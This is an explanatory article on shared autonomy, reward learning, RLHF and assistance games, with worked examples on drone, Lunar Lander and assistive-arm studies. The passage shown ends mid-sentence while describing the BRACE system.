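# Learning from people who stay in control, compared with learning a reward and acting alone

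## Why some systems can leave the human behind and others cannot

People help machines learn in two ways that look alike. Often a person judges a system's behaviour during training, software turns those judgments into a rule for acting, and the person's part ends. Chatbots get much of their manner this way, from the judgments of paid raters who never meet the chatbots' users. In other systems, the person stays involved while the system acts. A pilot steers a drone while a computer adjusts the controls, or somebody with paralysis moves a robot arm that helps complete the grasp. Roboticists call this shared control, or shared autonomy. A *user* (the person taking part) and an *assistant* (the AI system) both influence what happens during the task.

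A *standalone policy* is a rule for acting that needs no human input once training ends. Some tasks suit a standalone policy, but others still need a person present at *run time*, the period when a trained system does its job. Skill explains part of the difference, but it matters more whether the machine can observe everything that affects success.

### Basic terms

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. For example, in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked people to land a small quadrotor drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object in the room.

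The *state* is the situation at a given moment, so far as it affects what happens next. The assistant in this experiment received ten numbers describing the drone's position, velocity, angle, angular velocity and horizontal distance from the pad. An *action* is an available move. The drone had 18, each combining one of six movements (left, right, forward, back, descend or hover) with one of three turning options (clockwise, counter-clockwise or hold heading). A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. *Reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. In this experiment, it included a large bonus for a correct landing, a large penalty for a crash, and a running penalty for being far from the pad.

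Reward often arrives late, so a learner needs some way to judge a move before the result is in. The *action value*, or Q-value, does this. It is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A system with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest value.

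All this assumes that the system receives the whole state. Under *partial observability*, its observations leave out something that affects the reward, and it can only look for clues about what is missing. For example, none of the drone's ten numbers indicates which object the camera should face.

### How a reward-learning system sheds its teachers

Designers often cannot write the reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to compute success from the robot's sensors, and a rough formula can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designers wanted. Reward learning instead trains a model to predict people's feedback on behaviour, so the model can score behaviour that nobody has watched. Reinforcement learning, or some simpler procedure,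 then produces a policy that earns high predicted scores. At run time the policy acts without the people who gave the feedback.

An early version is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people trained a Tetris player by sending it reward signals as they watched, and by its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives a fuller account. The program learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It does not add up future rewards, because an attentive trainer weighs the long-term consequences before sending a signal.

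When no signal arrives, the algorithm leaves its model unchanged, since the trainer may be distracted or "might even have quit training altogether", satisfied with the result. The learned model keeps choosing actions either way. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the idea to neural networks and tested it on a bowling video game. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

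In all these experiments a person watched while the agent learned. Christiano and colleagues wanted to apply reinforcement learning to Atari games and simulated robots, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can watch for that long. Their answer was to run three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and learns from *predicted* rewards.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and a person says which looks better.
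3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are two clips, made up of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, then the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

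If two clips have equal total reward, the method predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If one clip leads by a point, its chance rises to about 73%. The method also assumes a 10% chance that any answer is random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

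The person could not leave too early. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons throughout training improved results and kept the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. But the finished policy is a function from observations to actions, with no input reserved for a person. (They also describe their method as a special case of an assistance game, a formal model in which human and machine share a reward function that only the human knows.)

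The same pipeline, applied to language models, is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has several versions, and in each of those described here the human raters are not part of the finished system. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes one-stage methods, such as direct preference optimization, which skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences gathered beforehand, from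 online RLHF, which can collect more during training.

RLHF no longer dominates the training of language models as it did in early 2023. Lambert now treats it as one component, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. But human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs for which the company uses outside workers.

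A chatbot does have a user at run time, but that person is usually not one of the raters, and the model receives their message as an ordinary observation. One message may not contain everything the model needs, which becomes important once a task runs over many turns.

### What changes when the goal is private

In shared control, Reddy and colleagues argue, the user holds relevant information that the agent cannot observe directly, so the agent will need the user's input "even after training". They contrast this with learning from human feedback, which suits settings where the agent has access to all the information relevant to the task, including the goals, and people are needed because the reward function is unknown at first or because guidance speeds up training. They also distinguish shared control from learning from demonstration and from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers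 a reward function from somebody's behaviour, because both generally need a person during training but not afterwards. Four years later, Reddy (2022) repeated the distinction unchanged in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*.

The 2018 assistant needs a person because it relies on the user's commands while it acts, not because it learned from human feedback. In the drone experiment, a person pressed a button at the end of each flight to record whether the camera faced the right object, and this feedback was part of the reward. During the flight, the assistant also received the user's current command alongside its sensor readings. Once training is over, removing the button does not make the policy fly worse. Without the commands, however, the assistant has no evidence about where the camera should point.

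A *private goal* is information that the user has but the assistant cannot observe, and it can differ from one run to the next. Reward learning recovers what stays fixed across runs, such as the fact that crashing is bad or that the camera should face the target, but no amount of it can recover which target the user has in mind on a given run.

### One in four

The drone task makes the limit easy to calculate. Before each flight, the experimenters picked one of four objects at random (a red chair, a gray chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door) and told the user which it was. The assistant's ten numbers did not identify the chosen object. To succeed, the drone had to land on the pad with its camera pointed at that object.

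Now take the user away and suppose that the policy flies perfectly. It lands on the pad every time, with the camera on one of the four objects. Its observations are the same whether the target is the door or the red chair, so its choice cannot depend on the target. If the four targets are equally likely, and the camera can face only one at a time, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{g} P(\text{target is } g)\,P(\text{camera faces } g) = \tfrac14 \sum_g P(\text{camera faces } g) \le \tfrac14$$

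Always choosing the door gives one in four. So does choosing at random. A policy that reaches the pad only 80% of the time has a ceiling of one in five, and better flying can lift that to a quarter but no further. (The quarter is arithmetic from the set-up. It isn't a success rate that anyone measured.)

More feedback doesn't help either. Suppose the reward model is perfect and gives one point for a correct landing. Over many flights, each of the four headings averages a quarter of a point, so all four have the same Q-value and training can't favour any of them. The same problem affected the simulated Lunar Lander game in the 2018 paper, where the assistant had no data on the landing site. Flying without a pilot's input, it succeeded in 2.6% of episodes. Some of that failure was surely due to poor flying, so the idealised drone shows the problem more clearly.

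A standalone policy could succeed more often if users had habits. If a particular user wanted the door on 70% of flights, a policy that always faced the door would be right 70% of the time. In general, a standalone policy in this task can be right no more often than the most common goal occurs, and it fails when the user wants something unusual. A user who is present can prevent these failures just by turning the drone toward the door, provided the assistant has learned to treat that turn as evidence of the goal.

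In the drone task, four buttons marked with the four objects would have put the target into the assistant's observations, and a standalone policy could then have done the whole job. Whether a goal is private therefore depends partly on the interface. Robots that take written instructions already receive some goals this way. The drone task is best read as a small stand-in for cases where no such menu exists. Reddy (2018), in *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work, says that a fully autonomous agent does well when the task is clearly specified and the agent can observe what it needs. Many tasks meet neither condition. A user may recognise a good landing spot on sight but be unable to define one in advance, and can then communicate the goal only by continuing to steer.

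### Four reasons to stay

A person may need to stay in control because they cannot easily communicate the goal to the system, or because the goal may change midway. Reddy describes a pilot tracking a herd of animals who wants to switch attention to individuals that unexpectedly appear injured. Even a precise instruction given before take-off could not have identified those animals. Reward-learning systems can also accommodate a change of goal, and Knox and Stone list trainers' ability to change the desired behaviour as an advantage of TAMER. However, the trainer has to return and do more training, whereas under shared control the user conveys the new goal through the same joystick as the old one.

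Some people stay in control because they want to, regardless of what the machine could do alone. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy. One participant was a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia and long experience of operating robot arms. With assistance, he finished faster both in simulation and on the physical robot. His success rate rose in simulation and stayed the same on the physical robot. He still ranked unassisted control first in both settings, even though two of the three assisted modes had felt less demanding to him in simulation.

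This result comes from one man, and Zhou and colleagues think his unusual expertise may explain it, since he had no training with the assisted modes. None of the 13 able-bodied participants who used the same kind of hardware ranked unassisted control first. But Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Gopinath and colleagues, which had 17 participants, four of them with spinal cord injuries. Some of the 17 preferred keeping control to getting the best task performance. For such users, an assistant that needs less and less from them may not be improving.

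The remaining reason is a duty to supervise. A law, an employer or caution may require someone to watch a machine and stop it when it goes wrong. The machine already has its goal, and the supervisor adds a second judgment about whether it is pursuing that goal safely.

Most of the *SAPS* experiments come close to this case, although the people in them were correcting errors and weren't legally required to be there. The robot policy had received its instruction in words, but it often failed when objects or tasks differed from its training data. On the physical robot, it succeeded in 8.3% of trials alone and in 77.4% when participants could take over. In a different benchmark, a simulated kitchen, the policy completed 91% of subtasks alone, and an expert user's corrections raised that only to 95%. As a policy improves, a person who is there to catch its errors has less to add. The drone user's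 contribution doesn't shrink, because even a perfect pilot that doesn't know the target would be right only one time in four.

Supervision therefore raises its own problems, such as keeping someone alert beside a machine that rarely fails. Research on shared control deals mainly with people who stay because the goal is theirs, they may change it, or they want to do part of the task themselves. Their input has to shape what the assistant does from moment to moment, so a stop button is not enough.

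## One continuing problem or two separate phases

When only the user knows the goal, a designer has two options. The machine can learn what the user wants and then act without further contact, or it can keep learning while it acts, with the user taking part until the task ends. Researchers formulate these as different mathematical problems, and the choice between them determines which plans the machine can consider. For example, a machine that must finish learning before it acts cannot plan to start the task and ask questions later.

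### The assistance game

The usual model of the continuing problem is the *assistance game*. Its two players share a goal but differ in what they know about it, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the model, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formal version with these parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world
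- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the user (H for human) and to the assistant (R for robot)
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next, given the current state and both actions
- $\Theta$, the possible reward parameters, of which one, $\theta$, is true
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which depends on $\theta$
- $P_0$, the starting odds for the state and $\theta$, which both players know
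- $\gamma$, the discount factor

Chance first picks a starting state and a value of $\theta$. The user sees $\theta$ and the assistant doesn't. At each step both see the current state and choose an action, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. They are trying to maximise a shared return:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

In the drone task, $\theta$ would be the object that the camera should face, and $A^H$ would be the pilot's commands.

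The reward does not explicitly include teaching or learning, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that sharing it gives each player a reason to teach or learn, since a better-informed assistant earns more reward for both. The assistant also has a fixed objective from the start, to earn reward for the user, whatever that turns out to require. It does not adopt the user's desires as its own. For example, a robot that learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee should help them get it, not want coffee for itself.

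### Treating the user as part of the environment

A game with two decision-makers is hard to solve because each player's best move depends on what the other will do. An older line of work avoids this difficulty by fixing the user's behaviour in advance. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies hidden-goal Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and nothing hidden. In the hidden-goal version, the user picks a goal from a finite list at the start of each episode, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and either may pass.

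The user in this model follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal. The rule "need not be optimal in any sense", but it is part of the problem description, like the laws of motion, so the assistant is the only decision-maker. After the assistant acts, the world changes, the user responds with known probabilities, and the world changes again. For the assistant, this sequence is a single random transition.

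Only the goal remains hidden, so the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) with a single agent. The full state consists of the world state and the goal, and the goal stays constant for the episode.

The same step works on the assistance game. Fix the user's policy $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ and treat $\theta$ as the invisible part of the state. The assistant can then summarise everything it has seen in a *belief*, a probability for each possible $\theta$, and update it by Bayes' rule whenever the user acts:

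$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Suppose the drone's four targets are equally likely at first. Suppose also that, at a certain heading, a pilot turns clockwise 70% of the time if the target is the door and 10% of the time if it is any of the others. One clockwise turn raises the probability of the door from 25% to 70%. A second clockwise turn, with the same probabilities, raises it to about 94%.

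A policy that does as well as possible with one fixed user is a *best response* to that user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look instead for the best pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the user. They count Fern and colleagues' model as a special case of their own, in which $\theta$ encodes a goal, but they treat the user as a second decision-maker, which they call crucial for modelling the incentive to teach. They prove that the best pair solves a single POMDP, in which an imagined coordinator sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the user a rule stating what to do for every possible $\theta$.

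The number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of targets. With 18 drone commands and four targets, the coordinator has $18^4 = 104{,}976$ rules to choose from for the user alone, at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) identified this growth as the weakness of the approach. They used the fact that the user has full information to find a more efficient method.

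Holding the user's behaviour fixed doesn't make the problem easy either. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even when the environment contains no randomness, which means that nobody knows how to solve it efficiently in general. But their proof relies on unusual cases, in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode is over and the assistant can no longer use the information. Most real users reveal more about their goals during the episode.

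Progress has still been slow. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues wrote in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the same two players meet repeatedly, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

### Learning first, then acting alone

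The reward-learning pipeline can also be modeled as an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this for apprenticeship learning, where a robot watches a person do a task and then does a similar one itself. They define a game with a learning phase, in which the user and the robot take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone.

During deployment, the robot gets no more evidence from the user, so a plan's expected score is its score averaged over the values of $\theta$ that the robot still considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's best policy is therefore to act as if the mean of its belief were the true $\theta$. Its remaining uncertainty affects its behaviour only through that mean, so a robot that is sure of the mean acts the same way as one that is very unsure but has the same mean.

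In the learning phase, demonstrating a task expertly, meaning as well as one can, isn't always the best way to teach a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot that assumes the person demonstrates expertly, as most methods for learning from demonstrations do. In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere from 0 to 1 and every value equally likely at first. The user goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

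Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below one half, takes the mean of that range, a quarter, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each instead, the demonstration is worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02. But a robot expecting an expert would infer that the two items are equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

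Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The mixed demonstration is therefore better once $\theta$ passes 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry remains better until $\theta$ passes 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same limits for the best pair of policies. An expert would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly one half.

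They also ran a simulation in which a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher also visited the other good area, giving up some reward on the way. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after watching the teacher than after watching the expert. It did best when it expected the user to be only roughly optimal, because a robot that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many goals that would produce the same route.

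No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret each route. The simulation is evidence of what good teaching could achieve, but it provides little evidence of how ordinary users teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do predict that experienced users will gradually depart from expert demonstrations, which would mislead a system that assumes they won't.

### What merging the phases permits

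A two-phase robot gets no more teaching after the hand-over, however good the earlier teaching was. This is the central point of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. Shah, then at DeepMind, explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL and credited the underlying model to Fern and colleagues and to Hadfield-Menell's group.

Shah compares two designs, a reward learner and an assistant. A reward learner has two modules. One interacts with the user to estimate the reward, and this estimate may be a probability distribution over several candidates. The other uses the estimate to choose actions that maximise expected reward. An assistant does both jobs in a single module, so its plans can take account of what it expects to learn later. Shah is comparing what a finished system does, not how developers trained it. They could use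 human feedback to train either kind.

Shah says that reward learning is equivalent to assistance that is both *two-phase* and *communicative*. In two-phase assistance, the exchange with the user comes first, and the system cannot ask anything once it starts to act. In communicative assistance, the user's actions provide information but don't carry out any of the task. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), which uses the same framework, defines assistance as communicative when the user's choice of action doesn't affect the next state.

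Without those two restrictions, an assistant can do everything a reward learner can, and more. The best assistant therefore does at least as well as the best reward learner on any given task, if we ignore the computation needed to find its policy. Shah describes three kinds of behaviour that account for the assistant's advantage.

An assistant can wait for information. Shah's example is a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether Alice wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. A sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because the module that bakes can't ask questions. It could put off baking until Alice returned, but that would delay the crust.

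Suppose a user has one of two possible goals, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and serving the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An assistant that commits now to the likelier goal gets 0.6 on average. If waiting reduces the value by 0.1 and the user's next input reveals the goal, an assistant that waits gets $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. With such input, waiting is better whenever the reduction is less than 0.4, which is the chance that the guess is wrong. Waiting can also be better when the input is imperfect. If the assistant reads the goal correctly from it 80% of the time, whichever goal is true, it averages 0.7 by waiting. At 70% it averages 0.6, the same as committing now.

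What should an assistant do in the meantime? Turner and colleagues study this in what they call *delayed-specification* games, where the user reveals the entire reward function at some random moment and conveys nothing before it. Their everyday examples are a driver between fares and a restaurant before the customers arrive. Suppose the user has the same chance $p$ of revealing the reward at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant can then do its best by treating the following as its reward until the news comes, with later steps discounted a little more heavily than usual:

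$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the reward of state $s$ averaged over all the candidate reward functions, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the assistant could get from $s$ onwards if it knew $R$ was the true reward function. A finished crust raises $V^*$ for all three pies, while adding the apples raises it for one and greatly lowers it for the other two. If the user will never reveal anything, the assistant can do no better than maximise the average reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude for a robot deployed alone.

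Another gain is that an assistant can skip questions that don't matter. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function before doing anything. It asks what time the owner likes dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, and eventually where they would want to hide if aliens landed. All of these questions are relevant to the reward function, but a person wouldn't ask most of them because the situations probably won't come up. A module that only estimates rewards has no information about which situations are likely to come up.

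Suppose ten decisions might arise but only one will, and each needs its own answer from the user. Asking about all of them in advance takes ten questions, while waiting until the decision arises takes one. A reward learner could ask only one question beforehand, but if the ten decisions are equally likely, it has a 90% chance of asking about the wrong one. Waiting saves fewer questions as more of the decisions arise, and none if all ten do. It also requires the user to be there and able to answer in time. If a decision must be made within half a second, asking beforehand may be the only option.

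Asking people early may also produce worse answers. Newman (2024), in a robotics thesis at Carnegie Mellon, notes that designers often collect preferences by showing people abstract situations and asking what they think they would prefer. These answers may not match what people prefer once they are doing the task, and they can't reflect preferences that change because of how the work goes.

Finally, an assistant can learn from what the user does during the task. In another of Shah's examples, a robot is loading dirty dishes into the dishwasher when it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. No one has asked or answered a question, but the robot can treat the person's actions as evidence because its model includes a user who acts on the world. A reward learner can also learn from behaviour, but only between episodes, so it would watch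 a person make one entire cake and then help with the next.

Alternating between learning and acting, say ten steps of each at a time, doesn't solve the problem, because the two modules still don't share information. Shah says that people often suggested this compromise, and that the 2020 paper included it to show why it fails. While acting, the robot has no reason to hold back the filling, because its plans don't account for the answer it will get in the next round. While learning, it still can't tell the dinner question from the one about aliens.

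A designer could repair all this by letting the acting module ask questions and plan around the answers, but the repaired system would be an assistant under Shah's definitions. The argument is about where designers draw a boundary inside a system, and they can build the single module however they like. Shah also says that the argument compares ideal agents and doesn't explain how to build one. A real assistant that only crudely approximates the ideal could easily do worse than a well-made reward learner, particularly on a task where all the useful questions can be asked at the start.

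### Why not state the goal and leave?

Such tasks are the basis for the main objection to keeping the user involved. If a user can state the goal fully at the start, the machine could take it as an input and finish the job alone. Engineers call this kind of policy *goal-conditioned*, meaning that one trained policy serves many goals and the user picks one for each run. The machine would not need to maintain a belief about the goal or wait to learn more. In the example with odds of 0.6 and 0.4, a user who names the goal at the start gets the full payoff of 1, compared with 0.9 from waiting.

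The theory partly supports the objection. Turner and colleagues prove that once the user has revealed the true reward, the assistant can do no better than follow an optimal policy for it from then on. If that happens at the first step, the assistant never has to make decisions while uncertain about the reward. Labelled buttons would have made the drone task work this way, and many office tasks already do. For example, someone who knows which folder they want and can type its name doesn't need software that guesses the folder from their clicks.

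But it asks a lot of the user, who must first put the goal into a form the machine can use. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, assume that users can't do this, so they leave the user as the main decision-maker and have the assistant give advice. Even professionals struggle to state the goal. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe how designers write reward functions. They choose one, eventually come across an unusual environment where it rewards the wrong behaviour, revise it, and repeat the process. At the start, the designer believed the reward function was complete. The machine would have had no way to detect the mistake, so it would have kept pursuing the wrong goal without treating it as uncertain.

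A complete statement can also cost more than it's worth. In the case of the ten decisions, a user who wants to leave has to supply all ten answers, while one who stays supplies a single answer. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) offers a way to express this in general. A speaker who knows the rewards chooses an utterance $u$ for a listener who will make $H$ decisions, and values it by

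$$U(u) = U_{\text{present}}(u) + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is how useful the utterance is in the current state and $U_{\text{future}}$ is how useful it will be, on average, in later ones. When $H$ is 1, a simple instruction about what to do now is enough. When $H$ is 10, nine tenths of the weight falls on situations that the speaker can't yet see, and the words have to convey what the speaker values in general. A user who stays can give the simple instruction every time.

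Goals that change partway through are a harder case, which the basic assistance game doesn't handle either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as static, and Fern and colleagues hold the goal constant for the whole episode. The pilot who turns from the herd to an injured animal may always have wanted injured animals to come first. In that case, the preference was part of $\theta$ all along, and a thorough enough instruction could have included it. If the pilot's priorities changed on seeing the animal, the instruction fails, and so does the standard game, because its belief update gives the pilot's old commands as much weight as the new ones. Designers can fix the game by letting the hidden goal change over time, but fixing the instruction requires someone who is still there to replace it.

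The objection also assumes that the machine will do all of the work. Fern and colleagues observe that once the assistant knows the goal, its problem becomes an ordinary MDP with nothing hidden. But the transitions in that MDP still include the user's next action, so the assistant has to allow for what the user is likely to do. Suppose Alice has come home, told the robot that the pie should be apple, and started peeling. The robot now knows the goal, but it still needs to predict whether Alice will want the bowl or the oven next. A policy trained to bake apple pies by itself would reach for the apple in Alice's hand.

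## What the assistant learns from the user: the goal, the outcome, or neither

A user who stays with a task gives the assistant clues to what they want with each joystick movement, key press or typed input, and can judge the result afterwards. In the drone experiment, the pilot sent commands during each flight and judged it by pressing a button at the end. A standalone policy gets neither kind of information while it works, so it has only what it learned from people in training.

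Designers differ over how much of the user's input an assistant should turn into an explicit goal. Some assistants estimate the goal from the input, and some use judgments of the outcome to learn how to respond to the input. Others prevent accidents or try to give the user more influence over what happens, without ever trying to find out the goal.

### Reading the goal from the inputs

Suppose a robot arm faces a cup on the left and a bottle on the right, and the user pushes the joystick left. How sure should the assistant now be that the user wants the cup? Bayes' rule needs the probability of that push under each goal, and a *user model*, a program that predicts what a user would do, supplies it. The usual model assumes that people mostly choose good actions and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief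 and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, write it as

$$P(h \mid x, g) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\,\text{cost}(h \mid x, g)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the input, $x$ the current position and $g$ a possible goal. The cost measures how far the input departs from the best one for that goal. $\beta$ sets how precise the user is. When it is zero, every input is equally likely, and when it is high, the user almost always picks the best one. The assistant then updates its belief as in the assistance game, multiplying each goal's probability by the probability of the input under that goal and rescaling.

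In the example, suppose a push has a cost of 1 if it is towards the wrong object, 0 if it is towards the right one, and one half if it is straight ahead. If the cup and the bottle start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, a push left multiplies the odds on the cup by $e$, about 2.7, and raises its probability to 73%. A second push left raises it to 88%. A push straight ahead leaves the probability unchanged because its cost is the same for both goals. If $\beta$ is 3, the first push left already raises the probability to 95%, so an assistant that overestimates the user's precision can commit to the wrong object after one slip.

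The assistant must also avoid counting its own movements as evidence of the user's goal. If it moves the arm towards the cup and then treats the arm's new position as a sign that the user wants the cup, it will become more confident in a guess that the user never confirmed. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) prevents this by updating the assistant's belief about the goal from the user's inputs alone.

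Reddy and colleagues compared Bayesian inference with two methods that need less prior knowledge. They used Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a small spacecraft to a landing site between two flags that the assistant can't see. For the Bayesian method, the assistant had a model of how the user would fly to each possible site, and the software added the most probable site to the assistant's observations. For supervised prediction, a neural network with a memory learned to predict the site from the sequence of states and commands, using data collected from the user. The remaining method made no prediction. It joined the user's current command $u_t$ to the sensor readings $s_t$,

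$$\tilde s_t = \begin{bmatrix} s_t \\ u_t \end{bmatrix}$$

and left reinforcement learning to discover what the command meant.

The test used a simulated user who flew well but reacted slowly, repeating the previous command 85% of the time. Bayesian inference worked best, followed by supervised prediction and then the raw command. The benefit depended on how far the assistant could depart from what the user asked for. Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference when a roughly correct user model exists, and supervised prediction when only the list of goals is known. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one simulated user whose flying resembled what the Bayesian method assumed.

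The raw command, by contrast, needs no list of goals, so the user can aim for any landing spot, including one the designer never considered. Most of the 2018 experiments used it. With it, the slow-reacting user's success rate rose from 15% to 28.7%, and all 12 people who played the game landed significantly more often with the assistant than without it. But the assistant has to learn by trial and error what a good user model would have provided from the start.

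### Acting before the goal is clear

In that comparison, the Bayesian assistant passed on only its best guess. Many shared-control systems give no help at all until confidence in the best guess passes a threshold. Javdani and colleagues call this approach *predict-then-act*. It works poorly when people don't reveal their goal until they have nearly reached it. When users steered a robot arm towards one of three bites of food, a predict-then-act assistant took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

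Javdani and colleagues instead act on the whole belief. For each goal $g$, their assistant computes $Q_g(x,u,a)$, the total cost to expect if $g$ is the true goal and the assistant takes action $a$ in state $x$ after the user's input $u$. It then picks the action with the lowest average cost, weighting each goal by its probability $b(g)$:

$$Q^{HS}(b,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

This is *hindsight optimisation*. It values the future as if the true goal will become known straight after the current action.

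Suppose the user wants one of two bites, and moving the arm forward leaves a cost of 5 whichever one it is. Moving left leaves a cost of 4 if they want the left bite and 8 if they want the right. If both are equally likely, moving left leaves an average cost of 6, so the arm moves forward, which is part of reaching either bite. It moves left only once the left bite is more than 75% likely.

The hardest part of the feeding task was pointing the fork downwards, which users had to do whichever bite they wanted. They controlled six kinds of movement with a two-axis joystick and a button for switching between modes. The 22 people included in the analysis succeeded more often and finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with either predict-then-act or unaided control, and they ranked it above predict-then-act. With hindsight optimisation, eight of them never needed the mode button. A fully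 autonomous arm was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

The results were less favourable to hindsight optimisation in an easier task, where ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to grasp objects on a table. It again saved time and effort, but they felt less in control than with predict-then-act and tended to prefer that slower method, though not significantly. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Early help seems to be worth the loss of control when the early part of the task is hard.

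The shortcut in the mathematics also limits what the assistant can plan. A robot using it could delay choosing a pie filling because it expects to know more in a moment, but it would never ask a question to find out. Javdani and colleagues argue that this suits shared control, where the user provides inputs constantly and would dislike an arm that moved into odd positions to test the user's response. The argument fails if the user lets go of the joystick to see what the arm will do. In their experiments, they also computed each $Q_g$ as if the user would give no further input and the arm would finish alone. This makes the calculation fast and protects it from errors in the user model, but it leaves out what the user is about to do.

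### Training the belief along with the controller

Hindsight optimisation calculates how to use a belief. BRACE, the system built by Farhadi and colleagues, learns how to use one. A neural network receives the probabilities of all the goals, together with the situation and nearby obstacles, and outputs a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The system then executes

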